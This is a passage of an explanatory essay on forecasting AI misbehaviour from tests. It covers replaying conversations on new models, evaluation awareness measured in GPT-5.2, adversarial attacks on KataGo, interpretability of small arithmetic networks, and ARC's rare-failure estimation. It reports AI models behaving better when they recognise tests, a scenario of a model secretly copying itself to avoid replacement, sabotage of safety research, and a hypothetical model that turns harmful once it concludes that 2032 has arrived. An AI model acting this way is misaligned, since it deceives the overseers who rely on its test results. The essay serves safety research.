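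Tools are the hardest part to replay. A web search returns different results a month later, and an unreleased model that can edit real files might do the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tried this on 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

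The mix of openings changed little in this study, because the releases followed each other within months and people used them for similar things. Even so, rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time.

A larger shift increased the error in an experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. Such replays are still useful to outside auditors, who can't see OpenAI's data.

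Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the forecasts were worst where use had changed most. They report errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6 for all dishonesty and similar misconduct, so the two figures must come from different calculations. But larger errors for those six kinds are plausible, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

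A new feature can suddenly change the mix of conversations. Suppose the energy company replays a year of conversations and correctly forecasts that model B will disclose six addresses per million conversations. After release, the company lets customers upload spreadsheets, and the share of conversations that contain a database row rises from one in 50,000 to one in 500. Model B now discloses 600 addresses per million, although the model has not changed and the forecast was right for the old conversations. OpenAI's study could not have detected this kind of problem because it excluded conversations with attached files.

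Turning a chat model into an agent is a more drastic change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it will. An agent in that position would receive a fire-safety policy, an email that mentions an upgrade and a stream of chat messages about lunch. It would have to work out that the upgrade concerned it, and it could run commands instead of choosing between two answers.

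Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between testing a system and using it: the inputs, the available actions, the interaction with an environment, and the processing inside the system. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether the test answers carry over to use is an open empirical question. Still, anyone relying on such a test has to show that behaviour stays the same despite all four differences, and a high score cannot show this.

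### When the model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens any inference from tests to use, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a share t of its conversations for tests. Let a be its harm rate in those conversations and b its harm rate in all others. The overall harm rate is then

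t × a + (1 − t) × b

If the model recognises every test, t is 1 and the tests measure only a. In use, t is small, so the harm rate depends almost entirely on b. For example, if a is zero, b is one in 1,000 and the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, no test will show the harm, but it will occur in about one in 1,050 conversations with users. A million more tests of the same kind would tighten the bound on a but provide no evidence about b, because they would sample from the wrong reference class, conversations that look like tests.

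Williams and colleagues measured how different tests and real use look to GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before it replies for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any thoughts about how its overseers would judge it.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
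|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its overseers, and tests for reward hacking check whether it games the measure of its success. The first column shows only that a model can tell a test from real use when asked. This was often easy, because the tests were formatted like exams or asked for a file with a telltale name. The column proves little on its own. For example, nearly all the competition problems look like tests, but a model has no obvious reason to do mathematics differently because of that.

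The other two columns are more worrying, because they show the model reasoning about the test while it decides what to do. But the 26.8% is an average over fifteen sets of tests, and most of it comes from one large set in which the model could sabotage safety research. The rate was 44% in that set and zero in eight of the others. To learn whether recognising a test *causes* better behaviour, researchers have to change only whether the model recognises the test, which some now try to do by altering its activations.

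Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem but doesn't solve it, because the model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. If the model takes simulated and real conversations for tests equally often, the forecast contains the same mixture of a and b as real use. The figures in the table are close enough to make this plausible for GPT-5.2, but they come from replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies in each conversation come from the previous model, and a more capable model might notice that it did not write them.

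### KataGo and opponents who look for weaknesses

Old conversations replayed on a new model include some attempts to make the model misbehave, but people had adapted those attempts to the old model. After release, they try variations on the new model and keep the ones that work. Those messages may be extremely rare in any sample collected before release.

A good record can then be very misleading, as an example from the board game Go shows. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

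The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger. The attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned to use the method without a computer, and it also worked against several other Go programs.

KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, and no reasonable number of ordinary games would have cast doubt on that. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that self-play is the likely cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions with ring-shaped groups, so it may learn to judge a group's safety in a way that fails on them. These positions are not hard in themselves, since amateurs easily learn to defend against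 the attack.

All of this concerns the KataGo of 2022. In December of that year its developer began to start a small share of the training games from positions with rings, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions. One of them beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that this fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536. <br>

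*Beyond the Board* describes a second weakness, called the "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games at a modest search depth, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move.

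Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of games at the deepest search. Another, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a search of 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. For the second defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models. This program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

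Later work has made more progress against the known attack. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In games started from 24 positions that already contained rings, the original attacker's success rate was 70% against a conventional network and 24% against the combined one. They did not train a new attacker against their program, which is the test that the earlier defences failed. KataGo itself adopted a transformer design in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. The attacks described above predate the new design, so their success rates do not apply to it directly.

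Each defended version's good record was accurate for the attacks in its training, but it did not hold against an opponent who was free to look for new attacks. The same applies to the energy company's forecast of six disclosures per million conversations. Once a customer discovers what model B does with the beginning of a database row, they can obtain a true address in 30% of attempts.

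## When does knowing a mechanism tell us about untested inputs?

An engineer who knew how model B completes database rows could have predicted its disclosures without sampling any conversations. Researchers rarely know a network that well. The clearest case where they do is a tiny transformer, with about 225,000 weights, that only adds two numbers.

### How a small network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network memorised these pairs, answering them perfectly and failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose quickly to almost perfect. Researchers call this late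 improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds. Let p be 113, let k be a whole number that sets the frequency of a wave, and write w for 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn each number n into two values, cos(wn) and sin(wn). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Combine the values for a and b into the values for a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
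3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which follows from a similar identity.
4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. In step 3 that happens only when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, and 9 − 7 leaves 2. With k = 1, the number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The scores are then:

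| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. With three, the margin is 3.5, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere. Using several frequencies matters more when p is 113, since a single wave with k = 1 would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

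This explains why the network can add pairs that were missing from its training data. The identities in step 2 hold for all values of a and b, so the network needs only the right coordinates for each of the 113 numbers. Each number appeared in about 68 of the training pairs, so an unseen pair is a new combination of numbers the network was trained on, and it combines them in the same way as any others. The explanation doesn't extend to an input such as 113, for which the network has no coordinates.

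To check the account, Nanda and colleagues used *ablation*, which means deleting part of a network's computation, or replacing it with zero or an average, to see what changes. They measured the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while deleting all the others reduced it by 70%. In another test, they deleted only the ten directions in the network's last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of a + b. The loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. If the network had also had a second way of adding, the loss should have stayed low.

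The account is still approximate. The five waves explain 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 79 of the 512 hidden-layer neurons do not fit a single frequency well. The model could in principle fail on an unseen pair because of something in the unexplained part. Nanda and colleagues could rule this out by testing every remaining pair, since there were fewer than 9,000, but nobody can test every possible input to a chat model.

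Examining the network's internals revealed a change that tests had missed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the wave mechanism grew steadily while the network's results on both training and test pairs barely changed. However, the researchers measured this growth using the five frequencies they had found in the finished network, and they had no way to predict when the improvement would come.

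### Same answers from different algorithms

Correct answers on every input don't show which algorithm produced them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. Both got all 3,481 possible pairs right. The ordinary transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other, whose attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight, used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

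The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line (or "slice") nearest the midpoint. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 add to 8, and 2 and 8 add to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The score for an answer c is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1.

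The Pizza network makes up for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. With three circles left, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network still got 100%. Exhaustive testing of the original networks could not have shown that only the Clock network would still get every sum right when compressed to three circles, because that claim is about what happens when the networks are changed.

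Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, that the output scores of a supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Its neurons also carry weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which compensate for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both Clock and Pizza networks as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

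These descriptions are compatible because they differ only in level of detail. The abstract one is enough to explain why both networks add correctly, but predicting what compression will break requires the more detailed one, because only it includes the weakness for opposite numbers.

A mechanism can also look messier than it is. Researchers who studied networks that *multiply* modulo a prime found waves of nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong mathematical tool. A network trained to multiply modulo 113 first uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, and then adds as before. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁹, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided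 by 7.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

If an explanation covers nearly all of a network's behaviour, we still want to know how much harm the unexplained part could do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered this for a simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

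The transformers use attention to take a weighted average of information from the four positions. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the network then copies whichever number dominates the average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, the number 40 gets nearly 70,000 times the weight of 31. But for 40, 39, 39, 39, the number 40 gets only slightly more than half of the total weight, so we should expect mistakes on inputs like this. The researchers also found that copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000, so a random test of 1,000 inputs would probably miss the problem.

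Their proofs use this knowledge to avoid running the network on every input. One proof relies on the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on simpler inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 31) and (7, 40, 7, 31), it must also be right on the mixture (12, 40, 7, 31). The proof therefore only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the value that would lower accuracy the most. This guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs.

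| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat a number that affects two parts of the network. The cruder proof uses the worst case for each part separately, as if the same number could be 10 in one part and 50 in the other. The better proof moves most of the number's influence into one part before taking the worst case, which doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of computing.

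Small gaps in an explanation can add up to a very loose guarantee. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation leaves out 20 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 point. If their signs are random, they will typically total 4 or 5 points, too little to change the answer. But without information about how the signs combine, a proof has to allow for a loss of 20 points, so it cannot guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified four matrices separately. Each simplification was nearly exact, but allowing for the worst combination of errors made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they suggest estimating the typical case in future work instead of proving the worst one.

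Testing 3,000 random inputs would usually show, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy is above 99%, which is higher than these proofs guarantee. The proof that checks simpler inputs guarantees only 95.3%, leaving nearly 800,000 inputs uncertified. But that proof has no sampling error, and it reaches its total by certifying particular inputs. The network will be right on those inputs however often they occur, even if an opponent chooses them. A sampled rate does not guarantee this, as KataGo's losses showed.

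Other researchers have extended the method, but only to other small networks. Yip and colleagues applied it to the hidden layer that earlier work on modular addition had treated as a black box. They found that its neurons act like the rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. The true error of this approximation was 3 to 5%, but the upper bounds they could prove were 48 to 70%, because they could not show efficiently how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses such proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The better explanation gave a shorter proof of a higher accuracy, and earlier explanations turned out to be incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

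In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study *circuits*, subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a task. Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing its outputs with the whole network's on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues did this for small image classifiers, then tested whether each circuit still matched the network for every slight change to those images. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. When the claim that a circuit matches the network rests only on samples, it is therefore a statistical generalisation, and it can fail on inputs only slightly different from those samples. When the researchers instead found circuits using software that proves the match for every slight change, all the circuits passed and were only a little larger. But finding a circuit took between three and 50 minutes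 instead of a fraction of a second, and such software cannot yet handle the largest models. The proofs also cover only slight changes to the chosen images.

A proof about safety also requires an exact definition of a harmful answer. Nobody has one as exact as "outputs the largest of four numbers", which a computer can check.

### Arithmetic in large language models

Large language models can also add, but not necessarily as neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, the largest of them Llama3-70B. It used three methods to find out how each model solved short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

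They began with *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a different problem, "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" again, replaced one component's activation with the saved one, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift means the component matters for the answer. They repeated this for every component and found a circuit made up of a few attention heads, which bring the numbers and the operator together, and many of the layers that process them afterwards. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the correct answer's score stayed at 96% of its normal level.

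Next they trained probes to read the answer from the activations at each layer. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes succeeded only from layer 16 onwards, at the last position in the text. This showed where the answer appears, but not how the model computes it or that the model uses the information the probes read.

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. Each of these rules slightly raises the score of the correct answer, and together they usually make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule.

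Ablation supported the account. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero because several rules help with each problem and some neurons fail to respond to cases they should cover.

This is mechanistic knowledge, and it allows some predictions. The researchers could tell from the numbers in a problem which neurons the model would need to solve it. They were much less able to predict whether the model would get a new problem right. They had expected it to fail where too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had *more* relevant neurons on average. These neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. In the modular-addition network, an identity ensures that the waves agree at the correct answer for every pair. There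 is no such guarantee that overlapping rules will add up to the correct answer for an untested sum, so an engineer would have to run the model to find out.

The 96% figure also comes from a narrow set of problems. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit with 100 problems for each operation and evaluated it on another 100, using only problems the model had answered correctly. The models they studied also process numbers of up to three digits as single units, and they note that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

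### Three rungs of evidence

Probes, ablations and patching answer different questions, and researchers often describe their results in the same words. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these questions using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Association* asks what goes together, *intervention* asks what happens if we change something, and *counterfactual* asks what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

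| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | We can read from this layer whether the model will refuse | This layer computes the refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new kinds of attack |
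| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Which change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other requests |

A probe gives evidence of association. Even if it predicts refusal accurately, the activations it reads may be a by-product of whatever causes the refusal, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

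Interventions such as patching and ablation can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour on average, but not that the component is necessary or unique. In the arithmetic models, for example, each rule affects the answers, but the models usually still work without any one of them. Similarly, a developer who finds activations that control refusal may have found one of several mechanisms, and an attack could exploit another.

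Joshi and colleagues consider claims on the counterfactual rung very hard to establish, even though they seem easier to test on a network than on a patient because we can rerun the network on the same input and change one activation. Changing one activation also changes many later ones, so researchers must specify which of those to hold fixed, and different choices can give different answers. Joshi and colleagues regard when patching yields a true counterfactual as an open research question.

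Moving from correlations to interventions or counterfactuals does not by itself extend a claim to new inputs. An experiment that intervenes on 100 prompts has still examined only 100 prompts, and a counterfactual established for one prompt applies only to that prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that extending the claim further requires a structural model, an account of how the parts determine one another. The modular-addition network has such a model, with identities that cover every pair of numbers, and researchers can check the coordinates of all 113 numbers. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts that make up every possible harmful request, so researchers can check a proposed refusal mechanism much less thoroughly.

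The evidence must also distinguish one structural model from its rivals, a property called *identifiability*. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, removing circles reveals the difference between the Clock and Pizza networks, which give identical answers on every input.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. For instance, some researchers described patching results by saying that a component "encodes" something or by calling a set of components "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues classified claims by their verbs and admit that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the figure measures loose wording and doesn't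 show that half of the findings are wrong.

Some researchers reply that a method needs no such guarantees if it works on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept this for exploration, but they point out that success on a practical task is still a result from a sample. It extends to untested inputs only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite cases where changing the inputs made probes less accurate and made steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, unreliable.

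## Can analysing a network's weights replace sampling for rare failures?

Nobody understands a large language model as well as Nanda and colleagues understood their addition network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate failure rates without such understanding. It wants a program that calculates from a network's weights how often the network will fail, even when failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

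*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the kind of failure ARC has in mind. A model works out the current year from every text it receives. It behaves well until it concludes that 2032 has arrived, and then does something completely different. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice other details that don't fit and recognise the test. If a program could calculate failure rates from the weights, the testers would no longer need a fully convincing article. They could describe a family of articles, with the president's name and other details filled in at random, and the program would calculate how often one of them triggers the failure, even if the answer is one in a billion.

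### Deducing a rate instead of observing it

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, gives a simple example of what such a program could gain. A second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose somebody finds, by studying the detector, that it labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and that each condition holds for one output in a million. Suppose also that the structure of the model and its inputs makes the three conditions independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

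10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure this. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ assumes that the three conditions are independent, which has to be justified from the structure because three million trials can't establish it. Suppose the second condition holds in 1% of the cases where the first does, and the third holds in 1% of the cases where the first two do. Catastrophes then occur once in 10¹⁰ outputs, a hundred million times as often as the product suggests. But three million trials would contain only about three cases of the first condition, and probably none in which the second also held.

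ARC uses a second example to distinguish the two kinds of estimate. A network takes in a string of n bits and outputs a number. A rough calculation from its weights suggests that the average output is 0, and we know nothing else about its structure. We run it on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is therefore 1. A *mechanistic estimate*, in ARC's sense, is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for n = 20, because it averages the 100 observed 1s with the original estimate of 0 for the other million or so inputs.

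If this network outputs 1 on every input, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong and sampling is exactly right. ARC accepts this, but points out that someone who samples infers that there is some reason for the outputs, and that it also applies to other inputs, without finding out what the reason is. A mechanistic estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure, so it can answer 1 only after it is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. Hume looked for a "medium" between past observations and a conclusion about new cases, and ARC in effect requires one for the estimate.

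### Why "mechanistic" has no formal definition

In a June 2026 overview of its research, ARC gives a working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so if two neurons are correlated in 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not rely on their being correlated in general.

The rule does allow random choices, as an example from number theory shows. Suppose a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. We pick 1,000 of them at random, and their scores add up to 40. Sampling treats these 1,000 numbers as representative, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. The mechanistic method assumes that the scores balance out overall and that one score is no guide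 to another. It therefore counts the other numbers' scores as 0, divides 40 by 2³⁰, and gets about 0.00000004.

ARC calls such assumptions heuristic because people can use them before proving them. In this case they work well. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that these totals stay about as small as they would if the scores were independent. But a mechanistic estimate is still a best guess. It assumes the typical case, whereas the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues assume the worst case, so it gives a more useful number but no guarantee.

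ARC's rule is harder to state than a ban on random sampling, but such a ban would forbid the harmless random choice in the prime-factor example and permit a method that tests every thousandth input and generalises from the results. Hilton reports that ARC's researchers can classify most methods with confidence, but cannot yet define the term in a way that lets outsiders check their classifications.

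ARC uses "mechanistic" more strictly than most interpretability researchers do, in that a circuit checked only on sample prompts would not support a mechanistic estimate. But its usage is also looser, because no human has to understand the explanation. An explanation can be as long and unreadable as the network, provided that a program can use it to calculate the right answer.

### The matching sampling principle

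ARC's central conjecture, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computing.

Write M_θ for a network with weights θ, π for the explanation, G for the estimator and ε for the error we are willing to tolerate. E stands for an average over random inputs x, and Var for the variance of the output. If we average 1/ε² random samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. A first version of the principle states that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that:

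1. G takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
2. G is as accurate as sampling: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

ARC points out a loophole in this version. The explanation π can be the answer, E[M_θ(x)]. G can then copy it out, which is fast and perfectly accurate but uses nothing about the network's structure.

To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output in a context drawn at random. The explanation may not depend on which context comes up. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for π to list the answers. The second condition becomes

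E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The accuracy is now an average over contexts. ARC can't require accuracy on every context, because a context could contain any program, and no explanation written in advance could cover every program. So even a perfect solution might be badly wrong about a context an attacker chose.

Matching sampling would also not be enough for rare failures. If the output is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate is one in a million, the variance is also about one in a million. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula allows a squared error of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or an error of one in 100,000, which is ten times the failure rate. An estimator that always returned zero would meet that tolerance. ARC's interest in rare failures therefore depends on the further hope that an estimator which matches sampling on all networks will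 do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to use.

### The case for the programme

ARC argues that explanations like this should exist because large deviations have causes. For example, a rough calculation might suggest that a circuit of simple logic gates with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, when the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal this gap. With so many possible inputs, the gap is too big to be chance, so something in the circuit must produce it.

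One possibility is that different gates share an input. In the circuit "(a and b) and (b and c)", for example, treating the brackets as independent gives a ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, probability of outputting 1. The true probability is 1/8, because only three bits have to be 1. An explanation that includes the shared b corrects the estimate without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49%, but an explanation that identifies the ten bits lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations, which takes fewer runs than sampling.

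If the principle holds, an explanation exists, but somebody still has to find it, which may be impossible from the finished weights alone. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its output for each input. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A stronger version of the principle requires that this take at most a constant factor longer than the training itself.

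Hilton, ARC's founder Paul Christiano and their colleagues are thus betting that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation a program can use, and that finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), with Hilton and Christiano as senior authors, admit that the first bet is bold. It implies that we could estimate how often one chess network beats another from the rules of chess and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having the networks play. The second bet seems even riskier, because mathematicians have explained many surprising regularities but often long after noticing them, and a large network may contain an enormous number. If both bets are right, a developer could detect Hilton's model of 2032 during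 training, even though it behaves well on every training input.

### A first attempt on small language models

ARC had tried to estimate rare outputs in trained models before it stated the principle. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task *low probability estimation*: given a model and an exact description of its inputs, estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to find by random sampling. (This is Gabriel Wu, while Wilson Wu was a lead author of the 2026 paper.)

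The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), with each token drawn independently. A "catastrophe" occurred when the model scored one particular token, such as "tree", highest as the next token. According to Hilton, they chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and gave each method enough computing for about 100,000 runs. They ran the models about a billion times to find the true rates.

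Their best method based on the models' internals splits each final-layer activation into two parts, one that directly affects the rare token's score and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand real activations yield a million artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of those would produce the token.

The rival method, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that make the token more likely. It draws from an altered distribution in which such inputs are common, and corrects for this when counting how often the token appears. If an input that produces the token is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of an appearance.

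Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method and then plain sampling. So on the only trained language models tested in this line of work, searching for inputs worked better than extrapolating from activations.

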